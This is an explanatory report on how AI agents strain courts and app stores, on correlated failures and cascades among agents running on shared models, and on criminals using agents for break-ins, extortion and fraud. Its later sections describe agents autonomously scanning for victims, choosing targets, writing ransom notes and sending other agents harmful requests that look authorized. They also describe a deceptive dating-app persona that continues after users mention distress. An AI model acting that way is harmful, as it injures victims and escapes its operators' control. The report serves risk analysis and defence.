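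Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that they still give AI too much credit. Household debt was rising over the same years, and people who fall behind on debts go to court unable to pay a lawyer. Federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of consumers also withdrew many cases in 2025, the year of the largest jump. The response adds that AI detectors are unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of text and tend to flag writing by non-native English speakers.

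A second study supports part of this criticism. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints, such as uniform sentence length and words that chatbots overuse. After subtracting the share of older complaints that the same test flagged, Cohen-Sasson estimated that 13.9% of recent free-form complaints showed AI drafting. But growth over the earlier average accounts for about 35% of recent filings by plaintiffs without lawyers. Either many people use AI in ways that leave no trace in the text, such as asking whether they have a case, or something else drove much of the growth.

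### Why a small surge can cause long delays

The simplest model of a queue has one line and one server, such as a clerk. Requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ a day, and the clerk can finish μ a day on average, with some taking longer than others. If λ is less than μ, the average time a request spends in the system, including waiting and handling, is

1 / (μ − λ)

The formula above follows from two standard results. The clerk is busy for a share ρ = λ/μ of the time, and the average number of requests in the system is ρ/(1 − ρ). Dividing that number by the arrival rate λ gives the average time. The table shows the average time for a capacity of 100 requests a day.

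| Arrivals a day | Average requests in the system | Average time in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 0.05 days |
| 90 | 9 | 0.1 days |
| 95 | 19 | 0.2 days |
| 99 | 99 | 1 day |

A 19% rise in arrivals, from 80 to 95, makes the average time four times as long. The clerk uses idle time to catch up after a busy morning. That idle time falls from 20% at 80 arrivals to 5% at 95, so each bunch of requests takes much longer to clear. At 100 or more arrivals, the backlog keeps growing.

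Requests that take longer to handle have the same effect because they reduce capacity, μ. If arrivals rise by 10%, from 80 to 88, and each request takes 10% longer to handle, capacity falls to about 91 and the average time becomes almost seven times as long. So the 76 cases of more complex requests matter as much as the 50 cases of more numerous requests.

Real institutions have more ways to cope than the clerk. The social court in Duisburg linked its sudden rise in urgent cases in late 2025 largely to AI. Still, its backlog grew by only 4.4% that year, and its average case length fell from 14.8 to 13.65 months, according to Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026). German social courts seem to have had spare capacity. They were finishing more cases than they received, so their pending cases fell from more than 445,000 in 2017 to 325,000 in 2024, according to UA.News' *Germany's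 social courts see surge in filings, some linked to AI* (2026).

American federal courts are not taking longer over cases without lawyers. But Shah and Levy found that, by mid-2025, the number of filings, orders and other events in the first 180 days of these cases had risen by 158% per court. A court can absorb extra work for a time without visible delay. If the model is right, delays will appear suddenly once the spare capacity is gone, and courts that track only average duration may notice too late.

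### Beyond government

The same mechanism affects any organization that must read what strangers send it. Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine, temporarily closed to submissions in February 2023 after receiving five times as many as usual. Shah and Levy contrast the magazine, which can turn writers away or hire more editors, with federal courts, which must hear their cases and depend on Congress to add judges.

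Apple's app store now receives about 378,000 submissions a week and has about 500 people to check them, according to *KI-Klagen überlasten Gerichte*, a German technology blog that relays the figures. If each reviewer works 40 hours a week, that leaves about three minutes per submission. The same blog reports that AI-generated songs made up almost half of new uploads to the music service Deezer in April 2026.

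A chatbot can write a convincing report of a software flaw in seconds, but the programmer who maintains the software may need hours to establish that the flaw does not exist. Many maintainers are volunteers. Suppose a project gets 100 reports a month, 15 of them real, and each takes two hours to check. The maintainers then spend about 13 hours checking reports for every real flaw. If 300 more false reports arrive each month, they spend about 53 hours.

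Some software projects pay for valid security reports, which encourages people to submit guesses. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, announced that it would stop paying. By his account, fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 had described a real flaw, down from more than 15% in earlier years. Agents can also find real flaws, so maintainers cannot ignore machine-written reports. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that agents have sharply lowered the skill needed to use hacking tools, which should increase both valid and invalid reports.

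Employers used to treat a job applicant's carefully tailored cover letter as a sign of real interest because it took an evening to write. Once an agent can write fifty such letters overnight, employers learn little about an applicant from the letter. Each opening also attracts more candidates, which lowers everyone's odds and gives them a reason to apply for even more jobs. Employers who fall back on personal referrals will favor people with connections.

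Academic journals and conferences rely on researchers to review one another's papers without pay. The number of reviewers grows with the number of researchers, while agents let each researcher write more papers. Editors will then have to ask more of each reviewer or reject more papers unread.

### New access, abuse and sabotage

Much of the new demand comes from people who had a good claim but no practical way to make it. Sell reports that about a third of the lawsuits against job centers that ended in 2025 led to at least a partial correction. The job centers' own errors or omissions caused about half of the reversals they made after objections. Fuchsloch, whose courts bear the extra workload, also calls easier access an opportunity and a success.

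Politicians disagree with these groups about how weak the additional cases are. Hesse's justice minister called the success rate of AI-written urgent applications extremely low. In Saxony, claimants won at least part of what they wanted in 24.4% of the 905 urgent applications that judges decided in 2025, slightly below the 26.1% of 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen. The 2025 figure covers all urgent applications, so AI-written ones may do worse. Neither side can prove its point because AI-written applications aren't labelled.

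American results are less encouraging. Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed 61.1% of the complaints flagged as AI-drafted and 53.6% of the others, and that the flagged complaints won no more often. The flagged complaints contained more legal citations and came more often from people with no earlier case in the sample. Chatbots seem to help newcomers write something that looks like a complaint without giving them a stronger case. Even so, if more people file and the same share win, more people win. Fuchsloch says that people who lose after a chatbot has raised their hopes tend to blame the court rather than the chatbot.

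In cases of abuse, the applicant knows that the claim is false. Schmitz and colleagues list Brazilian disability claims that came with AI-generated medical certificates. Saboteurs want to use up the office's time and may not care about the outcome. A few of the 84 cases were organized campaigns, including mass information requests and mass challenges to voters' registrations in the United States. Most involved ordinary people acting in good faith, so treating every additional request as an attack would mainly hurt them.

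### Responses and whom they exclude

Institutions can discourage requests or increase their capacity to handle them. Discouraging requests is usually faster, and increasing capacity is usually fairer.

| Response | How soon it can start | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Quickly, where the law allows them and a payment system exists | Poor people and people with small claims |
| Appointments in person | Quickly | People who live far away, are disabled or cannot leave work |
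| Limits on number or length | Quickly, where the law allows them | People with several disputes or a complicated one |
| Identity checks | Quickly where a digital identity system exists, otherwise after years | People without documents or digital skills |
| Lower benefits or stricter eligibility | After a change in the law | Everyone who was entitled before |
| More staff | After months or years | Taxpayers |
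| AI tools for staff | Quickly for single steps, slowly for whole decisions | People with unusual cases, if the tools make errors |
| Redesigned services | After years | Taxpayers at first, and people who need help with online forms |

Governments responded in 56% of the 84 cases, mostly with small steps. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added obstacles in 14 and changed the service itself in 13. In Japan, for example, officials used internet addresses to block some submissions to a public consultation. Schmitz and colleagues did not measure whether these steps worked. They expect obstacles to be effective because obstacles stopped earlier surges, and they worry that governments will choose this approach by default because nothing else is ready in time.

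The presidents of Germany's higher social courts have proposed a fee of 15 euros for each urgent application. Counting only the fee, a claimant disputing 200 euros would need a better than 7.5% chance of winning for an application to be worthwhile. For a dispute over 30 euros, the chance would have to be above 50%, so the fee would mostly deter small claims, including good ones. Refunding the fee to people who win would help, but not those who cannot find 15 euros before the rent is due. An organized group could send a thousand applications for 15,000 euros, so the fee might not stop it.

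Evidence from the US also suggests that a small fee may do little to reduce filings. Federal courts charge $405 to file a case, yet filings without lawyers rose steeply. Poor plaintiffs can ask to file without paying in advance, but Cohen-Sasson found that the share who did so fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. But federal cases may be worth more than benefits disputes, so German claimants could be more sensitive to price.

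VdK, a German association that represents benefit recipients, opposes fees and instead proposes a limit on length, which some European courts already have. A limit addresses 80-page applications and costs the claimant nothing, but it does not reduce the number of applications. Saxony's justice minister rejects a page limit and would prefer rules on how filings must be structured.

AI tools could help judges read long filings. Baden-Württemberg is developing an assistant that organizes and summarizes them, and some of its social courts will test it in 2027. Case files often contain medical records, so courts cannot simply paste them into a public chatbot. German law also requires a human to give the judgment. Such a tool makes long filings easier to handle, but it gives claimants less reason to keep them short.

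The NRV, an association of German judges, proposes assisted online filing to help claimants state their case from the start (NRV 2026). A form with fields for the disputed decision, the amount and the reason would produce short applications that a judge can compare with the file. Schmitz and colleagues favor this kind of redesign, together with digital identity checks to enforce a limit per person. Large projects of this type have taken some governments decades. The German justice ministers could not agree on a fee in November 2026 and asked a working group for proposals by February.

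## When many agents fail together

Courts and app stores are under strain because many people use agents separately. Organizations that hand their own work to agents face a different problem. If thousands of firms run agents on the same model, one flaw in it can stop or mislead all of them on the same day. Researchers call reliance on one model, or a few similar ones, a monoculture. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop variety.

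### Why more agents do not remove the risk

Suppose 1,000 firms each use an agent to pay invoices, and each agent fails on one day in 100. If the failures are unrelated, about 10 agents fail on a typical day, and 30 almost never fail on the same day. If all the agents run on one model and fail only when it does, all 1,000 fail together on one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. The average is 10 failures a day in both cases, but the firms' suppliers and banks can cope far more easily when the failures are spread out.

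Most real cases lie between the two. Correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two agents' losses move together, from 0 for unrelated losses to 1 for losses that always rise and fall in step. Variance measures how widely a loss swings around its average. Let each of *n* agents have a loss with variance σ², and let every pair of agents have correlation ρ. The variance of their total loss is the sum of *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average loss per agent:

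σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

| Number of agents | Variance if ρ = 0 | Variance if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | σ² |
| 10 | 0.1σ² | 0.28σ² |
| 100 | 0.01σ² | 0.208σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.001σ² | 0.2008σ² |

Adding agents shrinks the second term but not the first. With ρ = 0.2, the variance never falls below 0.2σ², the variance for five unrelated agents. An insurer that covers 1,000 such firms has spread its risk about as well as one that covers five unrelated firms.

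An insurer that estimates the formula's ρ from a quiet year will probably set it too low, because agents that share a hidden flaw look unrelated until something triggers the flaw.

### How one failure causes others

Agents also fail because other agents did. A purchasing agent that receives a wrong stock figure from a warehouse agent will order the wrong goods, and a supplier's agent may then change its production plan. If each failure causes *R* others on average, the first failure leads to *R* more, those lead to *R*², and so on. When *R* is below 1, the average cascade contains

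1 + *R* + *R*² + ... = 1/(1 − *R*)

failures, counting the first. That is 2 failures at *R* = 0.5, 10 at *R* = 0.9 and 20 at *R* = 0.95, so a small increase matters much more when *R* is already close to 1. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and a cascade can grow until it runs out of agents to affect.

A shared flaw makes cascades worse because it starts many of them at once. If it makes 100 agents fail in a large population where *R* is 0.9, about 1,000 fail in total.

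### Nagaraj and Lee's model

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) develop both ideas into a theory of systemic risk, the risk that a whole system fails, not just one firm. They work at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, but stress that the views are their own and the work is preliminary.

In their model, each agent's loss combines its own individual loss with the loss from any shock to the shared AI model, such as a bad update. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. In their example, the shock occurs in 3% of periods and adds 1 unit to each agent's loss, while the individual losses average 0.15, so the expected loss is 0.18. In a very large population the individual losses even out at 0.15 per agent, so the worst 5% of periods are the 3% with a loss of 1.15 and another 2% with a loss of 0.15. The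 average over those periods is 0.75, about four times the expected loss. Adding agents can't lower this average, which the paper calls a floor.

How far a failure spreads depends on *R*, the number of agents that each agent can affect multiplied by the chance that the failure passes to any one of them. In a random network with *R* = 2, a cascade that takes hold reaches about 80% of the agents. Splitting the population into 16 sealed groups limits it to about 5% of all agents if it starts in one group, but an attacker could start it in several.

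Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that defer to one another. If each agent adds a fraction λ of the others' average behavior to its own, losses grow by a factor of 1/(1 − λ), the same expression as for cascades. At λ = 0.6, losses are 2.5 times as large, and the floor rises from 0.75 to about 1.88. Constant deference only enlarges shocks that already exist. But if agents defer more in bad times, they can fail together even when each runs on a different model. In their example, λ is 0.1 in normal periods and 0.6 in the worst 3%, so average losses jump from 0.17 to 0.375 in bad periods without any shared flaw.

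Whether agents behave this way is uncertain. Nagaraj and Lee describe experiments by Hansen and Lee (2025), in which language models played a trading game first run with finance professionals. The models followed their own information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals, so they copied others less. But models told to maximize profit began to copy when copying was profitable. No experiment has tested whether deference rises in a crisis, and Nagaraj and Lee call that idea a conjecture. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites work that points in that direction, in which agents changed their choices when their own confidence was low and their peers seemed sure.

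Agents that can write to one another give failures a second way to spread. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an agent controlled by an attacker can send another agent a harmful request that looks authorized, and the second agent then acts on it with its own permissions. In one example, each failure causes 0.8 others on average through shared tools and passwords, which is too few for a large cascade. Persuasion adds 0.4, which brings *R* to 1.2, and a cascade that takes hold then reaches about 31% of the agents. The sum assumes that a persuaded agent passes on failures by both routes.

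In July 2026, behavior spread among agents that OpenAI was testing. A single incident cannot establish how readily that would happen in ordinary use.

### Can monitoring remove the floor?

Nagaraj and Lee's main policy claim is that monitoring cannot remove the floor on losses from actions that nobody can undo, such as a payment that the sender cannot recall. In their example, an exposed agent takes such an action with a probability of 50% during the shared shock and 1% otherwise, and each action causes a loss of 1 unit. The expected shortfall is then 0.304 per agent, however many agents there are, and better detection does not change it. Exposing half as many agents to the shock cuts it to 0.157, as does a safeguard that halves the extra risk from the shock.

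This result follows almost by definition from the assumption that monitoring acts only after the irreversible action. A rule that holds large payments until a person approves them would count as prevention in the model, so the claim is narrower than it sounds. The model also treats the shock as happening in a single moment. If a faulty update reached agents over several hours, a monitor that noticed the first bad payments could prevent the later ones. A later chapter follows events through time, but it reaches the same result from a similar assumption.

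The results also depend on the assumptions that the shock hits the whole population at once, that failures pass between agents independently of one another, and that the network of agents is random. The authors say the exact threshold for contagion would differ in a more realistic network, but they expect there would still be one.

The numbers are illustrative, chosen to make the mechanisms visible rather than estimated from any real market. According to the monograph, such estimates are unlikely to be possible soon, because an organization may have seen all its agents fail together only once, or never. A shared flaw, a cascade and mutual deference also look the same in aggregate data, although they call for different remedies. The monograph is useful for working out which features of a system to change, but it doesn't estimate how likely a systemic failure is.

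### Different models make similar mistakes

Choosing a different model from its competitors helps a firm avoid the shared flaw only if the models differ enough. Several studies have tested how different they are.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar among models from the same company and among more accurate models, even those from different companies. If that pattern holds, models' errors may become more alike as the models improve.

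Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, averaging three forecasts removes about 15% of the error variance, compared with 67% if the errors were uncorrelated. The 0.77 figure probably overstates how far the models share mistakes. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction.

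Combining models also helps less than one might hope. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model answered 98.4% of them correctly, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Weak models in the vote may explain part of that gap. For programming, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which voting among programs from five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Human programmers have the same problem to some degree. In a well-known test by Knight and Leveson, programs that different people wrote to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than would happen by chance.

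Shared judgments can matter even when no single decision looks like a failure. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview if the employers had chosen at random, and 75% if all of them had used one model. When each employer picked a model at random from a varied set, about 20% got none. Some of those people were probably unsuited to the job, so rejecting them everywhere was not an error. But applying elsewhere doesn't help an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way.

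These studies measure mistakes on questions and rankings. They provide little evidence about outages or faulty updates, which usually affect one company's models at a time. But they undermine the idea that a second model's answer is independent of the first's.

### Trading agents and the wider economy

Financial supervisors worried about common exposure long before AI agents existed. A bank can look safe on its own, but if many other banks hold the same investments or use the same risk model, they may all need to sell at once. Similar trading agents could have the same effect, even without communicating with each other. If they all respond to a fall in prices by selling, their sales push prices down further, which gives every agent another reason to sell.

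Hansen and Lee's finding that models copy less than people do is only partly reassuring, because agents on one model can reach the same conclusion from the same news without copying. When the researchers showed good news in red and bad news in green, without changing the stated probabilities, about a quarter of the agents' decisions became plain errors, such as buying on bad news. In a real market, a shared weakness like this could lead many agents to trade in the wrong direction at once.

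*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses older trading programs as a warning. Researchers think that interactions between such programs caused the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices collapsed faster than people could react. Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, expect personal AI assistants to negotiate with one another at similar speeds. For instance, two assistants might want the same holiday apartment, and one could give way in return for a payment that it spends on another of its user's requests. They ask how far such a market should connect to the rest of the economy.

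Permeability is the degree to which a market of AI agents is connected to the wider economy. In a permeable market, agents trade in ordinary money, and a crash among them hits household and company accounts directly. In a less permeable one, agents might use their own currency, with people or rules controlling its exchange for ordinary money. Losses would then build up inside the agents' market before reaching anyone's bank account, which would leave time to intervene. Riskier sectors might test agents in a sealed market first.

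Complete separation would defeat the purpose, since the assistant has to book a real apartment from a real owner. Any barrier protects people less as more business moves into the agents' market, because more of them depend on what happens behind it. A separate currency would not fix a flaw that the agents share. If they all misread a contract in the same way, the owner still ends up with the wrong booking.

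Tomašev and colleagues expect a highly permeable market to emerge by default, because no single company or government sets the degree of connection. A platform that slowed its exchange of agent money would lose customers to one that didn't. Adoption races lead firms to skip testing for a similar reason. They offer no experiments or data to support their proposals, so it is unknown how much protection partial separation would provide.

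### When people must take over

Many organizations plan to have staff step in when an agent fails, which works when failures are scattered. Shavit and colleagues imagined a lender whose chatbot fails on 1% of loan applications. If that lender receives 1,000 applications a day, staff must handle 10 of them, and a team that can handle 20 has capacity to spare.

On the day the chatbot fails on every application, the team handles 20 and leaves 980. From the next day, it can handle 10 old applications a day on top of the 10 new ones, so clearing the backlog by hand takes 98 days. If the repaired chatbot can process the old applications, the delay is much shorter, but applicants still wait until the outage ends. To handle a full day's work by hand, the lender would need a team 50 times as large, which would cancel most of the savings from the chatbot.

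Managers have little reason to pay for extra staff. Shavit and colleagues point out that the risk of a rare total failure isn't visible in daily operations, so employees who worry about it struggle to justify the cost. Over the years, the remaining staff may also lose the skill to judge an application without help.

When many agents fail together, a firm also loses its usual outside help. After a fire at one lender, applicants can go to another, and a competitor may send staff. But if competitors use the same model, its failure leaves them short of staff on the same day. An automated backup, such as a second AI system that checks the first, may also fail on the same input.

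### Varied models and circuit breakers

Some people argue that varied models and automatic shutdowns can contain this risk. The case for varied models is strong. Suppose the agents in Nagaraj and Lee's example were split evenly among five models instead of all running on one, and each model failed independently in 3% of periods. All five would fail together about once in 40 million periods, and the average loss in the worst 5% of periods would fall from 0.75 to about 0.38.

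The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but the evidence on shared errors shows that models' mistakes are often correlated. Variety should help a great deal when one company has an outage or releases a faulty update, but less when models share a misjudgment learned from similar training data or when agents influence one another.

Variety also disadvantages the firms that provide it. If law offices picked a model from the Colombian test, they would all choose the one that scored 90.5%. A firm that chose a weaker model would make more errors, while the benefit of a more varied market would go mostly to others. Without a rule or a payment to encourage it, firms will probably buy less variety than they would collectively want.

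Stock exchanges use circuit breakers that pause trading when prices fall by a set amount. Shavit and colleagues suggest a similar automatic shutdown for agents, triggered by warning signs such as a surge of new jobs from unknown accounts. Speed matters because failures can multiply quickly. If each failure causes two others, 31 agents have failed after five rounds and 1,023 after ten. Stopping the cascade at the fifth round instead of the tenth prevents almost all of the harm.

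A circuit breaker helps much less when a flaw reaches every agent in the first round, and it can't reverse payments that have already gone out. Stopping agents can also leave work half done. For example, an agent that shuts down while arranging a meeting may have invited only two of the five people. Shavit and colleagues therefore propose that agents prepare a notice in advance to send if they stop.

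A circuit breaker also takes all the agents offline at once, which the lender's small team could not handle. An exchange can halt trading for a few minutes with little harm, but a hospital that relies on agents to sort incoming patients needs enough trained staff on duty before it can safely switch the agents off.

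## How criminals use agents for break-ins, extortion and fraud

A criminal group has to find victims, deceive them or break into their computers, collect the money and keep it. Agents now do much of the early work at very low cost, but they help far less with keeping the money and avoiding prison.

### What agents take over and what stays scarce

A gang that wants to extort companies first has to find some with weak defenses. Agents can check thousands of organizations in the time a person needs for a few. They can also write fluently to each victim and converse with hundreds of people at once. After a theft, they sort the stolen files to find the ones the owner would pay to keep private. Reading a million files by hand could take longer than stealing them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a member of a Russian-language crime forum who used the company's model, Claude,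 to turn stolen browsing records into profiles of the victims.

Companies publish threat-intelligence reports like this one about misuse they have detected. They see only their own customers' activity and choose which cases to publish, so the reports cannot show how common a crime is.

Agents help criminals much less with moving money. Every payment has to arrive somewhere, and someone has to turn it into money that a criminal can spend. *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), from the EU's police agency, Europol, describes how ransomware gangs depend on cryptocurrency and on offshore services that hide where a payment came from. An agent can apply for a bank account, but the bank can still freeze the account.

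Criminals also need partners they can trust, whom they find and vet on online forums that police infiltrate and close. Europol reports that criminal marketplaces don't last as long as they used to, and that their operators often shut them down and keep the users' money. In June 2025 police in several European countries closed Archetyp Market, a drug market with more than 600,000 users, and arrested its administrator in Barcelona. Two other large markets shut soon afterwards. But the trade recovered within months. A new market opened in July with 41,942 listings and had 63,979 by the end of November.

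Agents could make arrest either less or more likely. Investigators often identify attackers by their habits, such as reusing code (Murphy and Stone, 2025, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*). Code written by a model shows fewer of those habits. But agents also make mistakes. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes a July 2026 case in which an agent accidentally exposed its own files to the internet. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, could then read the records of the whole operation.

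The bottleneck formula applies to gangs as well as to software firms. If a gang spends 60% of its time finding victims, breaking in and writing demands, and agents make that work ten times as fast, the gang as a whole works only about 2.2 times as fast, because laundering money and recruiting take as long as before. A gang could gain more by buying laundering from specialists, and Europol describes a growing market in such services.

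### Break-ins and extortion

The first well-documented case of an agent running most of an extortion campaign dates from the summer of 2025. One person used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, against possibly 17 or more organizations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The agent looked for vulnerable systems, collected passwords and copied files. It also read the victims' financial records to suggest how much each could pay, and it wrote the ransom notes. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' data rather than locking their computers as ransomware gangs do. The demands mostly ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

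In the same report, Anthropic describes a seller in Britain who offered ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. The seller seemed unable to write the encryption or fix faults in the program without Claude. This is an example of uplift, because Claude helped someone sell a product they apparently could not have made alone. Anthropic did not say how many people bought the ransomware, or how many victims paid a ransom in either case.

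Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers accounts the company banned between December 2025 and August 2026. Several belonged to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. One of them broke into an online software provider and used its systems to take data from about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Another attacker took data from thousands of organizations through a different software provider, using Claude to help understand the provider's systems and build tools for copying data in bulk. In a third case, an attacker went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

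Some of these criminals stole the keys that companies use to buy access to AI models, then ran their attacks on the victims' accounts. One stolen key lasted about three weeks. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, Amazon found a campaign in which attackers used the AI access from stolen keys to search for more keys. An attacker who does this has almost no computing costs, and the activity appears to come from the key's owner.

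Small teams and individuals also ran large campaigns. A Russian-speaking criminal who had demanded up to $2.5 million for one victim's data attacked about 30 AI companies in four days by repeating a method that had worked once. The attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and did not get it. A French-speaking hacktivist, who worked alone according to Anthropic, targeted 42 organizations connected with European politics and got into at least 14. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included users' political opinions from one campaign platform, then published a search service for looking up people in the targeted movement by name.

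On November 13, 2026, the FBI issued an alert about a free program called ARTEX (reprinted in Hays Post, *FBI warning*, 2026). Its developer released it in July 2026 so that organizations could test their own security. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents carries out the steps. The FBI says that various attackers have used it since August, and that some went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. In South Korea, criminals used it to steal the personal data of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. In another case, attackers broke into a backup service and then tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 of its customers. The Vanguard USA reports that they gained access to these accounts, but the FBI mentions only attempts.

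The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies and a commercial version are still circulating. In early November, researchers counted more than 1,600 installations visible on the internet, although some may belong to legitimate testers. The program has no model of its own, and attackers mostly connect it to cheap models from DeepSeek, so no single company could stop the attacks by closing accounts.

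In a second notice in December, the FBI said that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against government, police and other critical organizations since at least October. The bureau did not name the attackers, announce any arrests or say how many victims there were (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

These campaigns are similar in scale to some state-backed operations. Anthropic connected one group to Russian espionage and counted more than 20 target organizations. CrowdStrike, a security company, attributed about 140 breaches in 11 days to a Chinese group that used ARTEX. However, the Russian group pursued particular officials and drone makers through their suppliers and spent days studying one stolen product, whereas the criminals mostly took whatever they could reach. Agents seem to have reduced the difference in how much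 work the two can do more than the difference in how patient they are. Anthropic's conclusion that state-backed groups and criminals now differ mainly in intent, and no longer in sophistication, therefore goes too far.

Anthropic also found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. The agent in the Unit 42 case had more freedom. After a single instruction from its operator, it compared known software flaws by severity and by how many people used each product, then picked targets itself.

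### Why neglected systems are most exposed

Murphy and Stone call organizations "trailing-edge" if they rely on old software, employ few security staff and install updates slowly. Such organizations are common. In a British government survey cited by Murphy and Stone, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

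Before AI, neglecting security was often a reasonable gamble. A person had to do much of the work in every attack, few people had the skill, and some of those who did feared arrest or could earn a good living at a software company. Vulnerable organizations far outnumbered the attackers with time for them, so a small firm could hope that nobody would attack it.

Suppose that breaking into a small clinic takes a skilled person 20 hours, worth $100 an hour, and that one attempt in ten ends in a payment. Each attempt costs $2,000, so the attack is profitable only if the clinic would pay more than $20,000. With an agent that succeeds as often and costs $50 an attempt, that threshold falls to $500. If collecting and laundering each payment costs the gang another $3,000, the threshold is $3,500, which many clinics could still pay. If only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds against a well-defended company,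 a $50 attack is profitable only if the company would pay more than $500,000.

The second danger is that AI could speed up attacks. When a software maker publishes an update, attackers can study it to learn which flaw it fixes and then attack anyone who has not installed it. Murphy and Stone expect AI to shorten that work, so an organization that catches up with today's best practice may still update too slowly. A senior FBI official said in September 2026 that faster discovery of flaws is already forcing organizations to install updates more often, according to CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*.

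An organization's risk depends less on its size than on how well it maintains its systems. The FBI says that ARTEX is especially good at finding supplier portals, old services, staff applications and other systems that get less attention than a company's main products. Large companies have many such systems. Small organizations that rent their software from a large provider may be better protected than those that run their own, because the provider installs the updates. But a break-in at the provider can expose all its customers, as it did for the 200 organizations in the ShinyHunters case.

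Murphy and Stone's argument was a forecast, and later evidence supports it only partly. The 17 victims of 2025 included the kinds of organization they worry about. But many of the best-documented victims of 2026 were large, including an airline, an energy company and banks, possibly because large victims are more likely to notice a break-in and to attract investigators. No published count shows whether attacks on small organizations have risen faster than attacks on large ones.

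Murphy and Stone also doubt that neglected organizations will prepare in time. Companies tend to spend more on security after an attack than before one. They rarely have to compensate customers whose data leaks, so they can underinvest without bearing most of the cost. Judging whether AI helps defenders enough to offset all this would require a fuller treatment of models of attack and defense.

### When a fraudulent conversation pays

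Fraud depends on persuading people, which used to take a lot of labor. In 2012, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley published an economic account of this, starting from the fact that most people will never pay and the fraudster can't tell in advance who will. Murphy and Stone cite him for the conclusion that attackers rationally choose targets who are very likely to pay.

An approach pays when

*d* × *g* > *c*

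where *d* is the density of viable victims (the share of people contacted who end up paying), *g* is what the fraudster gains from each, and *c* is the cost of a contact. It is the earlier rule for when an act becomes worth doing, applied to a crowd.

Suppose a fraudster contacts 10,000 people and two of them pay $1,500 each, bringing in $3,000. If each contact requires a conversation that costs $2 of a person's time, the conversations cost $20,000 and the fraudster loses $17,000. If an agent holds the same conversations for 5 cents each, they cost $500 and the fraudster makes $2,500. The share of people who must pay for the fraudster to break even falls from about 13 in 10,000 to one in 30,000, so groups of people who were previously too careful to be worth the trouble become targets.

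Herley used this reasoning to explain why so many scam emails tell absurd stories. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but answering the replies takes time. An absurd story puts off people who would drop out later, so the fraudster talks only to the most trusting. The table compares two hypothetical scam stories, each sent to 10,000 people, and assumes that each person who pays loses $1,500.

| Story | Replies | Payers | Profit at $2 per conversation | Profit at 5 cents per conversation |
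|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd | 20 | 1 | $1,460 | $1,499 |
| Plausible | 1,000 | 2 | $1,000 | $2,950 |

In the model, an absurd story earns fraudsters more than a plausible one when people do the talking, because it scares off skeptics. Agents remove the need to scare them off, and the plausible story then earns almost twice as much as the absurd one. The model therefore predicts that fraud will become both more frequent and harder to recognize. The usual advice to look for clumsy language and unlikely stories will protect people less.

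A case from April 2026 shows how much labor agents save. An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, according to Anthropic, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. The personas produced about 2.36 million messages. At half a minute per message, people would need about 19,700 hours to write them, or the full-time work of about 245 people for the two weeks. The apps charged users for further messages and matches.

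The studio still needed real people for about one profile in four. These paid workers could appear on live video or follow users on social media, which made the app look genuine. Claude seldom had a reason to refuse, because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play and did not show the deception or the payments. In a few conversations, the persona carried on after users mentioned serious illness or distress.

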